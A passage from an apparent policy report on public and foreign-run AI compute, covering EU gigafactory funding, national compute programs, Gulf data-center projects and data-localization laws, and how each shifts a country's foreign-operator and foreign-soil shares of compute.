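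The EU's AI gigafactories have a headline cost of €30 billion. Private investors would provide €20 billion, and the EU and its member states €10 billion. Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, and the participating states must at least match it. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reported that 18 member states had signed the joint purchasing agreement.

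The consortium that builds a site must raise the construction money itself. Governments only promise to buy computing time once the site is running. The EU will commit at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. At that rate, the €1 billion would support equipment worth about €5.9 billion, so most of the program still lacks its public funding.

Industry-led consortia will operate the gigafactories. The computing time that governments buy will go to public and private users in the participating states. The operators can sell the rest to customers anywhere in the world.

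### Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and Canada

Britain's program is the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for universities, industry and the public sector. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that a £250 million first stage paid for Dawn at the University of Cambridge and Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. Both are running, Isambard-AI with 5,448 Nvidia accelerators and Dawn with about 1,000 from Intel. In 2025 the government pledged more than £1 billion to make the resource twenty times larger by 2030.

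India mostly pays private companies to provide compute. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with ₹103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion) over five years, including ₹45.6 billion for compute. The first target was 10,000 GPUs, and by late 2025 the government had signed up companies offering about 38,000. Startups, researchers and public bodies rent the GPUs at a subsidized price. CNAS credits India with 11 sovereign AI projects, more than any other country. Four are infrastructure programs from the first half of 2026, including one of the country's largest AI clusters.

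Japan also subsidizes domestic cloud companies. In April 2024 its economy ministry awarded up to ¥72.5 billion to five of them, most of it to Sakura Internet. Separately, AIST, a public research institute, has run a supercomputer with 6,128 H200s since January 2025. Universities and companies can pay to use it.

In 2025 South Korea's government budgeted ₩1.46 trillion for about 13,000 accelerators and chose three Korean companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, to install and run them. The accelerators are for universities, research institutes, startups and the teams building national AI models. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to South Korea, about 50,000 of them for the government's program and the rest for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai.

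Canada announced a C$2 billion compute strategy in December 2024. It allocated up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million for private data centers and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for compute. One of the first large awards, C$240 million, went to the Canadian AI developer Cohere, which planned to use a new data center in Canada run by the American company CoreWeave. That compute belongs in cell B even though the Canadian government helped pay for it.

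| Program | Public money | Promised | Running or under contract | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | €2.6 billion | Five times the earlier AI capacity | About 57,400 GPUs, mostly in machines that predate the program (late 2026) | Public computing centers |
| EU gigafactories | €10 billion planned, about €1 billion of EU money firm | At least 600,000 accelerators | None | Industry-led consortia |
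| UK | £250 million, then over £1 billion pledged | Twenty times the 2025 capacity by 2030 | About 6,500 accelerators in the first two machines | Universities |
| India | ₹103.7 billion, under half of it for compute | 10,000 GPUs at first | About 38,000 under contract (late 2025) | Private cloud companies |
| Japan | Up to ¥72.5 billion in the April 2024 awards | Depends on each company | 6,128 GPUs at AIST (2025), plus the subsidized companies' own | Private cloud companies and AIST |
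| South Korea | ₩1.46 trillion in 2025 | About 50,000 GPUs for the government program | About 13,000 bought (2025) | Private cloud companies |
| Canada | C$2 billion | No overall chip target | Large public supercomputer not yet built (end of 2025) | Public centers and private companies |

The chip counts mix old and new models, and chips under contract may not be available to users yet.

### One hyperscaler's year

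The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought about 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, in 2024. The whole EuroHPC network, which the EU and its partners have built since 2018, has about 12% as many GPUs. The seven gigafactories would have about a quarter more accelerators than Microsoft bought that year, but they would use a newer generation of chips and open about four years later.

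There is a similar gap in electric power. Amazon reported in October 2025 that it had added more than 3.8 gigawatts in the previous 12 months. EuroHPC JU expects a gigafactory to need 100 to 250 megawatts, so seven would need 0.7 to 1.75 gigawatts, less than half of what Amazon added in that year. HammerHAI will need about 0.7 megawatts. Amazon's figure covers ordinary servers as well as AI accelerators, so the comparison somewhat overstates the gap.

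These comparisons show that public programs are too small to displace the hyperscalers worldwide. They could still change a single country's shares, because Microsoft and Amazon spread their additions over many countries and use a large part of them in the United States. For example, if British companies and universities rented only 10,000 accelerators abroad, the 6,500 in Cambridge and Bristol would change Britain's foreign-operator share considerably.

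### What slows the programs down

Money is often the first obstacle. A public program needs a budget that survives changes of government, and a joint program needs several such budgets. Britain's new government shelved plans for an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh in August 2024, then revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. Salmon describes long arguments between the new government and its predecessor over whether the predecessor had ever allocated the funds. For the gigafactories, the states took longer to pledge even their own share of the money than the original timetable allowed.

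Private partners may also dislike the terms. In 2025, South Korea invited bids for a national AI computing center in which the public sector would hold 51% and could require the companies to buy out its stake. Two rounds of bidding that spring drew no bidders. The government dropped the conditions, and a group led by Samsung SDS applied in October. Revising the terms took several months and left private companies in control of the center.

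Once funded, a program needs a site with enough electricity, which gives existing supercomputing centers an advantage. HammerHAI will use less than a quarter of the 3.2 megawatts that its predecessor in Stuttgart used, so it should need no new power line. A gigafactory needs between 140 and 360 times as much power as HammerHAI. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and warned that grid delays put about a fifth of planned data center projects at risk. An 18-month schedule is therefore realistic only for consortia that already have a grid connection or are well advanced in getting one.

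CNAS researchers wrote in 2026 that chip production had come to limit how fast companies could build AI compute, and that even American AI companies could not get enough chips. A government that orders a few thousand chips once is a less attractive customer than a hyperscaler that orders hundreds of thousands every year. HammerHAI had waited eight months by November, which fits this explanation, but ordinary manufacturing and installation could also account for much of the wait.

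Even when chips are available, a gigafactory with 100,000 accelerators costs €4 billion to €5 billion, or €40,000 to €50,000 per accelerator, including its share of the building, cooling and network. If that share is €45,000 and the equipment lasts five years, or 43,800 hours, the operator has to earn €1.03 per accelerator for each hour of use to recover the cost when every accelerator is always in use. This rises to €2.05 at 50% use and €3.42 at 30%, before electricity and staff. A national center that serves only residents has fewer ways to fill idle hours than a hyperscaler, which can serve customers from other countries or run its own AI work.

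This is why the gigafactory tender asks bidders for letters of intent and signed contracts from future customers. It also allows hyperscalers to be among the largest early customers, from which Open Future, which campaigns for public digital infrastructure, infers that European demand alone may not be enough at first. The group also doubts that European AI companies will need such large sites, since many may want to adapt existing models instead of training new ones. Its skepticism is reasonable, but the sites haven't been built, so nobody can measure their use yet, and demand for AI compute has grown quickly elsewhere.

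The intended users of smaller programs often don't know how to use a supercomputer. Bastian Koller, who manages the Stuttgart center, told Faye that industrial users expect a service that looks like a hyperscaler's and no longer want to type commands into a terminal. He said that nobody would use even a very advanced system if its builders hadn't considered users' needs. The center gives each customer a regular contact person. Such support is hard to extend to thousands of firms, and it requires skilled staff, whom private AI companies also want to hire.

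### Replacing rentals or adding users

How much a new public computing center lowers the foreign share of a country's compute depends on who uses it. Suppose a country uses 100 units of compute, of which foreign companies run 80, and the government opens a center with 20 units. If the users are university groups that rented nothing before, the total rises to 120 and the foreign share falls from 80% to 67%, though foreign companies still run 80 units. If the users are companies that cancel foreign rentals, the total stays at 100 and the foreign share falls to 60%.

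The amount of computing power that foreign companies run falls only in the second case, but a declaration is equally hard to check in both, because 40 units are outside those companies' records either way. The new 20 would be hard to hide, since governments publicize such machines. The public ranking that placed JUPITER fifth lists the performance of many of them, but not who uses them or for how long.

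The EuroHPC supercomputers and Britain's two machines look closer to the first case. They grew out of academic supercomputing, and their slow reviews and modest allocations suit research better than a commercial service. Without them, some university groups and startups would surely have rented cloud time, but probably much less than they now receive for free.

The AI factories could later increase foreign rentals. Koller said that the Stuttgart center designs its services so that customers can move to a hyperscaler and back. If the center's 20 units help startups grow until they rent another 10 from foreign companies, those companies would run 90 of 130 units. Their share would fall from 80% to 69%, but the amount in their records would grow from 80 units to 90.

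India's and Japan's subsidies are more likely to replace rentals, because they pay domestic companies to offer the same kind of service as hyperscalers. An Indian startup that would have rented GPUs from Amazon can get them more cheaply from an Indian company, which moves the work from cell A or B to cell D. Low prices also attract users who could not afford the market rate, so only part of the subsidized use replaces rentals.

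A national program can add unrecorded compute without the government buying the chips. In South Korea, SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, trained a model called A.X K1 with grants from a government program. The company obtained its own H200s and used between 1,024 and 1,536 of them for about 73 days, according to the CNAS index. That is 1.8 million to 2.7 million accelerator-hours, at least two and a half times the São Paulo booking. If the company owned the chips and kept them in South Korea, no foreign cloud company has a record of the job. Without the program, SK Telecom might have rented the compute abroad, used the same chips for another purpose or not trained the model at all.

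Unlike most of these programs, Canada's fund for smaller companies can increase the use of computing run by foreign companies. It refunds part of their spending on cloud computing, at a higher rate for Canadian services, but foreign services have also been eligible. A company could therefore use the refund to rent more from an American hyperscaler.

The gigafactories could affect the shares most because they are large and commercial. European companies might use them for training that they now run on computing power rented from American hyperscalers. But the tender lets hyperscalers that take capacity in a gigafactory control the services they sell from it, and exempts those services from some of the sovereignty conditions. A French company that rents gigafactory capacity from Microsoft would still be Microsoft's customer, and Microsoft would still have its billing records.

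## Domestic data centers run by foreign companies

When a foreign cloud company opens a data center in a customer's country, the customer's work can move there and still appear in the cloud company's records. If the São Paulo company rented in Brazil instead of the Netherlands, its compute would move from cell A (foreign operator, foreign soil) to cell B (foreign operator, home soil). The move would also change which governments could demand a copy of the invoice.

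### Jurisdiction by territory and by nationality

The territorial principle lets Brazil send inspectors to a data center in São Paulo, whoever runs it. It also covers conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects in Brazil. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 relies on the nationality principle, which gives a country authority over its own companies abroad. The act lets prosecutors with a warrant obtain data that an American company stores on a foreign server. Richardson and colleagues point out that China has comparable laws. Because the CLOUD Act serves individual investigations, it would not produce a count of each country's accelerator-hours.

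Researchers disagree about whether a government gets more power from authority over the territory where data centers are located or over the companies that run them. Lehdonvirta and colleagues favor territory, because a state's laws are hard to enforce on machines abroad and the host state may object. Richardson and colleagues think that authority over American operators may be the US government's second most far-reaching way to influence foreign AI development, after chip export controls.

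Which government has more control probably depends on the task. Inspectors need to enter the building to examine the machines or switch them off, which favors the host state. Obtaining billing records requires authority over the company that keeps them, which favors the company's home state because it can fine the company there. The host state could still forbid disclosure, leaving the company unable to obey both states' laws. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims with host states, as it has under the CLOUD Act.

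### The operator and the landlord

The building, the chips and the cloud service can each belong to a different company. Oracle, an American company, sells a cloud service called Oracle Dedicated Region that runs in a data center the customer chooses. The customer controls who may enter the data center and, according to Oracle's *Dedicated Cloud Build Readiness*, is responsible for space, power and cooling. Oracle installs the machines, then monitors and maintains them around the clock, according to its *Dedicated Region Overview*.

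The building's owner could tell an inspector how much electricity the machines used, but the same amount of electricity can run old chips or new ones, for one customer or 50. As the operator, Oracle is in a much better position to know which chip models are running, under which accounts and for how long. The classification therefore uses the operator's nationality rather than the building owner's.

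Oracle also sells Alloy, a version in which it supplies the technology and a local partner operates the cloud. The Emirati telecom company du uses Alloy for its National Hypercloud, whose customers include Dubai's largest taxi operator, according to Telecompaper's *Du deploys sovereign cloud for Dubai Taxi Company*. The taxi company's compute belongs in cell D (home operator, home soil). If the taxi company had its own Dedicated Region in the same building, with the same software, its compute would belong in cell B.

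### Who runs data centers outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues made the most detailed estimate of how often foreign companies run domestic data centers. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about "sovereign compute projects" in each of 193 countries and checked the sources by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment, which they used as a proxy for computing capacity.

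| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few projects, but theirs cost on average more than two and a half times as much as the average project in the dataset. These shares are very uncertain because a large part of the investment is in projects whose operators are unidentified. If American companies ran all of those projects, their share of investment would rise from 48% to 84%. If domestic companies ran them all, the domestic share outside China would rise from 11% to 47%. For AI projects, the American share could be between 56% and 81%.

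If the unidentified investment had the same mix of operators as the rest, the American share would be 75% (48 / 64). That is probably too high, because news reports usually name Amazon or Microsoft when one of them is building a data center, and the unidentified projects are much smaller on average than the American ones.

The paper also reports that foreign companies operate data centers that account for about 53% of the investment, but this counts Chinese companies in China as foreign. Chinese companies outside China account for 1%, so the foreign total is about 49%. It would be 85% if foreign companies ran all the data centers whose operators are unidentified.

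Including planned projects distorts the figures. Some planned data centers don't have an operator yet, which increases the share with no identified operator. A multibillion-dollar announcement also counts as much as a finished data center of the same price, although 12% of the projects had already reported delays, cancellations or other major setbacks.

The definition of an operator is also broad, covering both companies that sell cloud services and companies that only run the facility. Before checking each case, the researchers treated certain companies as operators by default, including Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to customers with their own servers. Equinix would not normally know how many accelerator-hours those customers use, so American companies have billing records for a smaller share of computing than the 48% suggests.

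The 48% figure is also based on where data centers are and who runs them, not on who rents them. Microsoft's data centers in Ireland, for example, serve customers across Europe, and compute that a German customer rents there belongs in Germany's cell A. The figure therefore can't be used directly in the formula for any country's foreign-operator share.

Foreign companies often run the data centers that countries build at home. Among projects with an American or Chinese operator, American companies accounted for all the investment in 26 countries, and Chinese companies did in eight. But the study found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa.

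### The census of cloud regions

A 2025 study by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford counted what cloud companies offer rather than what they invest. It covers nine companies with about 70% of the global market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China; and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. According to ITPro, the study found 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI accelerators.

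In 24 of the 33 countries with such regions, customers can rent chips suited to training AI models. The other nine offer only chips for running finished models. The United States has 26 of the regions, China 22 and the EU 27. Brazil is the only South American country with any, and South Africa is the only African one.

Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI regions at home that a domestic company runs. This is partly because the study covered a chosen set of cloud companies that included none from India or Korea. The study acknowledges that smaller local companies may add meaningful capacity. Because of this selection, every region counted in Japan, India or Brazil is in cell B for local customers, meaning that it is in their country but run by a foreign company.

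Most of the hardware uses Nvidia chips, although American and Chinese cloud companies are investing in their own designs. The accelerators in a country can therefore be run by a company from a second country and use chips from a third.

The October 2023 census also found GPUs in Argentina, Chile and Peru, each of which had one region offering the old V100. Those countries are missing from the 2025 results, either because the companies withdrew the chips or the researchers changed what they counted.

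The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the Oxford method and describes it in *The geography of AI compute*. A later version automatically queries seven cloud companies' systems and counts availability zones, the smaller units that make up a region. The OECD grades each zone by its best chip, so a zone with a few H100s gets the same grade as one with 10,000. It classes the V100 as suitable for adapting a model but not for training one. The OECD has yet to add Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave. Because its count excludes Oracle and clouds reserved for a single customer, it leaves out some of the largest new projects in the Persian Gulf.

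### The United Arab Emirates

The Gulf states are building data centers with almost every combination of owner, operator and customer. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found three cloud regions in the United Arab Emirates, none with GPUs, and two in Saudi Arabia, one of which offered V100 GPUs. The table shows the main projects since then. Each project is listed under the cell that applies when a customer from the host country rents the chips.

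| Project | Owner or funder | Operator | Cell for local customers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi government cloud | Abu Dhabi government, with G42 infrastructure | Oracle | B | Running |
| Stargate UAE | G42 pays for the buildings | OpenAI and Oracle | B | First 200 megawatts in commissioning |
| Core42 and e& compute service | Emirati companies | Emirati companies | D | On sale since July |
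| Humain data centers | Saudi state-controlled company | Humain, partly through joint ventures | D | First sites running, others under construction |
| Amazon's Saudi region | Amazon | Amazon | B | Due to open in December |

G42, the leading Emirati AI company, is involved in most of the UAE's projects. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser, controls the company. Its subsidiary Core42 sells cloud services, and another subsidiary, Khazna, builds data centers.

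Abu Dhabi's government cloud runs in Oracle Dedicated Regions on Core42's infrastructure. According to CNAS, a government department owns the cloud and Oracle operates it. Nvidia says it serves 25 government bodies and more than 15,000 people a day. The cloud is government-owned and its sensitive data stays in the emirate, but the compute is still in cell B because a foreign company operates it.

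The CNAS index lists a budget of $3.54 billion for this cloud of about 4,000 accelerators. According to Nvidia's account, the figure is that high because it is the budget for Abu Dhabi's whole digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, which is 13 billion dirhams.

The same department signed a second cloud agreement in March 2025, with Microsoft and Core42, according to the Department of Government Enablement (2025). That compute belongs in cell B if Microsoft operates the service and in cell D if Core42 does.

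Stargate UAE is much larger. G42 is building the one-gigawatt cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that G42 is also paying for the buildings. The cluster costs about $30 billion. Khazna has finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. That first stage will have as much power as one of the EU's planned gigafactories.

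Much of this compute may never count as the UAE's. If an Emirati bank rents chips there from Oracle, the compute counts toward the UAE's cell B. If an Indian company rents them, the compute counts toward India's cell A. If OpenAI uses them to run ChatGPT, the compute counts toward the United States' cell E (home operator, foreign soil). This is true even when the people typing the questions are Emirati, because they are paying for answers and OpenAI is the organization using the chips.

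Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced AI models. That sounds more like access to OpenAI's services than renting accelerators. An agreement on state declarations would need to specify whether the UAE should declare the computing power on its territory or the computing power its own organizations use, because the two totals could differ by most of the cluster's capacity.

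Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase of Stargate UAE is expected to continue with added protection, but officials may spread the rest of the planned five-gigawatt campus across the country and put some of it underground.

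A customer of a damaged Amazon region might move to an Amazon region abroad, going from cell B to cell A but staying in Amazon's records, or it might decide that a local company is safer. Operators also have a reason to hide their sites. Oracle is opening more data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but is wary of revealing where they are (Nagraj 2026, *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*). Inspectors would find secret or underground data centers harder to count from satellite images, so they would depend more on billing records.

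Emirati companies also compete with American operators. In July, Core42 and the telecom company e& began selling AI compute located in the UAE to customers at home and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *e& UAE and Core42 partner to deliver sovereign AI infrastructure at scale* (2026). Use by Emirati customers falls in cell D. For a Kenyan customer, Core42 is a foreign operator, so checking Kenya's declaration would require reports from Core42 as well as from American companies.

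### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, operates its data centers itself. It is owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that the state oil company Aramco holds a 49% stake. Either way, Humain is a Saudi operator, so Saudi customers who rent from it are in cell D.

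Humain's joint venture with the American companies AMD and Cisco is harder to classify. Its first AMD accelerators are running and have customers, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). The partners plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 and to reach one gigawatt by 2030. If Humain controls the venture, the venture counts as a home operator. If an American partner ran the machines and kept the customer accounts, the compute would count as domestic but foreign-run (cell B).

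In October, Humain, a Saudi state company, announced 84 megawatts of new Nvidia capacity, including 50 for an unnamed American customer. Those 50 megawatts would count in the United States' cell A, though Humain would hold the customer's usage records. Only the other 34 megawatts could add to Saudi Arabia's own total.

Humain has also announced far more computing capacity than it has chips for. In November it signed two loans totaling up to $667 million. The smaller loan provides up to $293 million for GPUs that need about 25 megawatts. The larger one pays for substations and power lines that could serve one gigawatt, 40 times as much. Nexithon Technologies thinks Humain is betting that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. But Humain may equally have to order power equipment years before it needs it. In September, Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt started building the first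 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

Amazon is investing $5.3 billion in a Saudi cloud region with three availability zones, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), in *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб*. Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, expected the region to open in 2026. A Saudi bank that moved from Amazon's data centers in Europe to the new region would reduce the country's foreign-soil share but not its foreign-operator share. If it moved to Humain instead, both shares would fall.

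### American export promotion

American policy now encourages companies to sell whole AI systems abroad. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program for groups of companies that offer a package of chips, servers, cloud services, models, security and applications. Each group must say who will build, own and operate the data centers. The groups that the department selects can seek federal loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help.

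Although the order does not require an American operator, a foreign government that buys the full package also buys a cloud service, and its supplier will often want to run it. A government that buys only the chips can more easily hire a domestic operator. The program is therefore likely to put more compute in cell B than chip sales alone would.

Stargate UAE predates the program but follows the same idea. It was the first deal in OpenAI for Countries, which helps governments build AI capacity in coordination with the US government, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says it will expand Stargate AI infrastructure project to the UAE*. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. When the two governments announced the campus in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would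 operate its data centers. Reuters reported that under a preliminary agreement, G42 would get a fifth of the chips and American companies would get the rest.

Richardson and colleagues recommend that Washington look for ways to keep American companies in operating roles abroad, because foreign buyers may eventually find substitutes for American chips, which would weaken export controls. Governments that want control over their own systems may resist. American companies have responded with "sovereign" products. Stanford HAI's *The commercial landscape of AI sovereignty offerings* finds that these products can increase domestic control but often only rearrange a country's dependence.

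In November 2025 the US Commerce Department also allowed two local operators, G42 and Humain, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Chips they rent to domestic customers are in cell D. If the reporting requirements cover customers and hours of use, the US government could have better records of that compute than of the compute Amazon rents to a bank in Riyadh.

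## Data-localization laws and where computing takes place

Data-localization laws require certain data to be stored or processed inside a country, which gives customers a reason to move from foreign data centers to domestic ones. But most of these laws regulate where the data is, not who runs the machines, so they lower the share of a country's compute located abroad more reliably than the share run by foreign operators.

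### Four duties

The term covers four duties with very different effects on computing.

| Duty | Example | Compute that must move | Can a foreign operator keep the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a copy at home | Company accounts in the UK | Almost none | Yes |
| Store only at home | Payment data in India | Storage, but not all processing | Yes |
| Process only at home | Public-sector data in Indonesia | All work on the data covered | Yes, if it has a data center there |
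| Use a domestic or foreign-proof operator | Cloud services sold in China | All work for the customers covered | Usually only as a supplier to a local company |

The UK's Companies Act of 2006 lets companies store their accounts abroad if they keep a copy in the UK, according to the OECD study *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023). Sweden requires companies to keep accounting information in the country for seven years. Storing these records does not require AI accelerators, so these laws do not change where AI computing takes place.

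In April 2018, India's central bank ordered payment companies to store their payment data only in India, though they may keep a copy of the foreign part of an international payment abroad. Guidance from 2019 allows them to process payments abroad if they delete the data there and bring it back to India within 24 hours or one business day, whichever is shorter. A payment company could therefore comply while running a fraud-detection model on accelerators in Singapore.

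Indonesia's Government Regulation 71 of 2019 requires operators to manage, process and store data in the country unless the government finds that the necessary storage technology is unavailable there. Del Giovane and colleagues describe this requirement as covering all data, but a later review of Southeast Asia, the OECD's *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation*, lists it as a public-sector rule. The OECD's reading fits the regulation better, since most private companies are allowed to use foreign data centers, although financial regulators set their own terms.

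Australia also restricts processing, but only for its national system of electronic health records. The system's operator may not hold or process records abroad if they contain personal or identifying information. Patients and registered healthcare providers can still open the records while overseas.

China restricts who runs data centers as well as where they are. Companies need a license to sell data center and cloud services, and China has long kept most foreign companies from getting one. Chinese companies therefore run the Amazon and Microsoft clouds in China and hold the customer accounts, which puts a local customer's compute in cell D (home operator, home soil). In 2024 the government began a pilot that lets foreign companies fully own such businesses in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan. A French law from the same year is milder and requires some state bodies to choose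 providers that protect their most sensitive data from non-European governments.

In practice, a rule about where data is stored can also restrict where it is processed. Under China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017, operators of critical infrastructure must store personal information and "important data" in China, and may transfer it abroad only after a security assessment. The Chinese regulator loosened the thresholds for other companies in March 2024. But Del Giovane and colleagues note that the regulator counts access from abroad as a transfer. Analyzing records stored in Shanghai on a server in Frankfurt would therefore require the same clearance as keeping a copy there.

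Some countries require access to data but not local storage. Denmark required companies to store their bookkeeping data in the country until 2015, then began requiring them to make the records available to the authorities instead. Brazil's data protection law sets conditions for sending personal data abroad, but *Data Centers* (2026) notes that the law has no general requirement to store data only in Brazil. Brazilian banks can use foreign clouds if the central bank has an information-sharing agreement with the other country's supervisor. The banks must decide in advance which countries and regions may store or process the data. Those decisions could be more useful for counting compute than a localization law, because they show where a bank's computing may take place without forcing it to move.

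### A bank moves from Singapore to Jakarta

Suppose an Indonesian bank rents accelerators from Amazon in Singapore to screen payments for fraud. A 2022 rule from Indonesia's financial regulator requires commercial banks to keep their systems in data centers in Indonesia unless the regulator approves an exception. Amazon has had a cloud region in Jakarta since December 2021, so the bank can move the work there and keep the same supplier.

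If Indonesia uses 100 units of compute and the bank accounts for 10 of them, the shares change as follows:

| | Before | Bank moves to Amazon in Jakarta | Bank moves to an Indonesian cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign operator, foreign soil (A) | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Foreign operator, home soil (B) | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Home operator, home soil (D) | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Foreign-soil share | 50% | 40% | 40% |
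| Foreign-operator share | 80% | 80% | 70% |

The rule allows either move. Amazon already runs the bank's software and, under the American chip rule of November 2026, can ship advanced accelerators to Indonesia without the license that an Indonesian cloud company needs. The bank is therefore more likely to end up in the middle column, where Amazon keeps its billing records.

But a local region does not always have the chips a customer needs. In the October 2023 census, the Netherlands was the only country outside the United States with H100s for rent, so a bank elsewhere that was required to process its data at home would have had to use older chips, buy its own H100s or do without. Buying its own would have lowered the foreign-operator share, and doing without would have lowered the country's total.

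### New regions and in-country processing

Demand, electricity and political relations probably matter more than localization laws in determining where companies open cloud regions. Google opened a region in Jakarta in June 2020 and Microsoft followed in May 2025, long after Indonesia's first localization laws, which the OECD traces back to 2012. But Amazon opened a region in Malaysia in August 2024 and Microsoft did so in May 2025, although the OECD lists no localization measures there. It lists four in Vietnam, where neither Amazon nor Microsoft had opened a region by the end of 2025. Localization laws can also deter operators if the terms are strict or unclear.

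AI services need more than a local region. When a customer sends a request to a model, the operator often routes it to whichever data center has free accelerators, sometimes in another country. The customer's files can stay in Tokyo while the model that reads them runs in Oregon. Companies have therefore begun to sell in-country processing as a separate option:

- In October 2025, Amazon let customers keep requests to Anthropic's Claude models between its data centers in Tokyo and Osaka, or between those in Sydney and Melbourne.
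- In November 2025, Microsoft promised in-country processing for its Copilot assistant in Australia, Britain, India and Japan by the end of the year, and in 11 more countries during 2026.
- OpenAI also expanded its local options for business customers that month, to countries including India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. That offer was for stored data and did not guarantee that the models would run there too.

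This kind of processing brings accelerators into a country without adding to its own compute. If a Japanese bank uses Copilot, Microsoft is the user of the chips, just as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT in Abu Dhabi. The compute therefore counts toward the United States' total, in cell D if the machines are in Oregon and in cell E (home operator, foreign soil) if they are in Japan. Moving the processing to Japan changes neither of Japan's shares, and a provider report on foreign customers would omit it in either location.

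### Why training is less bound

Localization laws cover particular records, such as bank transactions, patient files and government documents. A developer can train a large model without any of these, using web pages, books, computer code and text generated by other models. It can copy this material to wherever chips and electricity are cheapest. Training produces a file of weights, which the developer can send to any country where it wants to run the model.

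Running a model differs from training it because each request may contain a protected record. A hospital that wants a summary of a patient's file has to send the file to the model, and under a strict law the model must run on a machine inside the country. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) forecasts that demand for running models will grow far faster than demand for training, which would push compute toward users and sensitive data. It also forecasts that the largest training jobs will stay on very large systems.

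Privacy and localization laws can restrict the training of a medical-imaging model as much as its later use, because training requires scans of real patients. Developers can sometimes remove the identifying details, or train on each hospital's machines and combine only the results, a method called federated learning. Once a model is in use, many everyday requests, such as those to write code or advertisements, contain nothing that a localization law covers.

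The effect of a data-localization law depends on how a country uses its compute. If 50 of a country's 100 units of compute run models and a fifth of that work involves protected records, a strict law covers 10 units. As running models takes up a larger share of the total, the same law will cover more compute.

### How many laws there are

Del Giovane and colleagues counted 96 localization measures in 40 countries by early 2023, drawing on national laws and existing databases. They included only explicit requirements to store or process data within the country. More than two-thirds of the measures required local storage and banned transfers abroad, or allowed transfers only case by case. These stricter rules made up 91% of measures in non-OECD countries and 35% in OECD countries.

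The number of data-localization measures depends on the definition. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank that opposes such measures, counted 144 in 62 countries in 2021, up from 67 in 35 countries in 2017. An OECD count for 2021 found 92 in 39 countries. ITIF's count is higher partly because it includes rules that restrict data transfers without explicitly requiring local storage, since these can have the same result.

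The two series also suggest different trends. ITIF's count more than doubled in four years, while the OECD's rose by only four between 2021 and early 2023. Growth has been faster in Southeast Asia, where the OECD found two measures in 2012 and 12 in 2023, ten of them strict. Vietnam has since added a Data Law, in force since July 2025, which requires companies to get a ministry's approval before sending "core" data abroad.

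None of these counts shows how much computing the laws affect. Singapore's Companies Act of 1967, which concerns business records, counts as one measure, and so does Indonesia's rule for its whole banking industry. In the 2023 count, 13% of the measures concern business records and about the same share concern financial data, though accelerators are far more useful for banking than for storing old accounts.

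### What the laws do to trade

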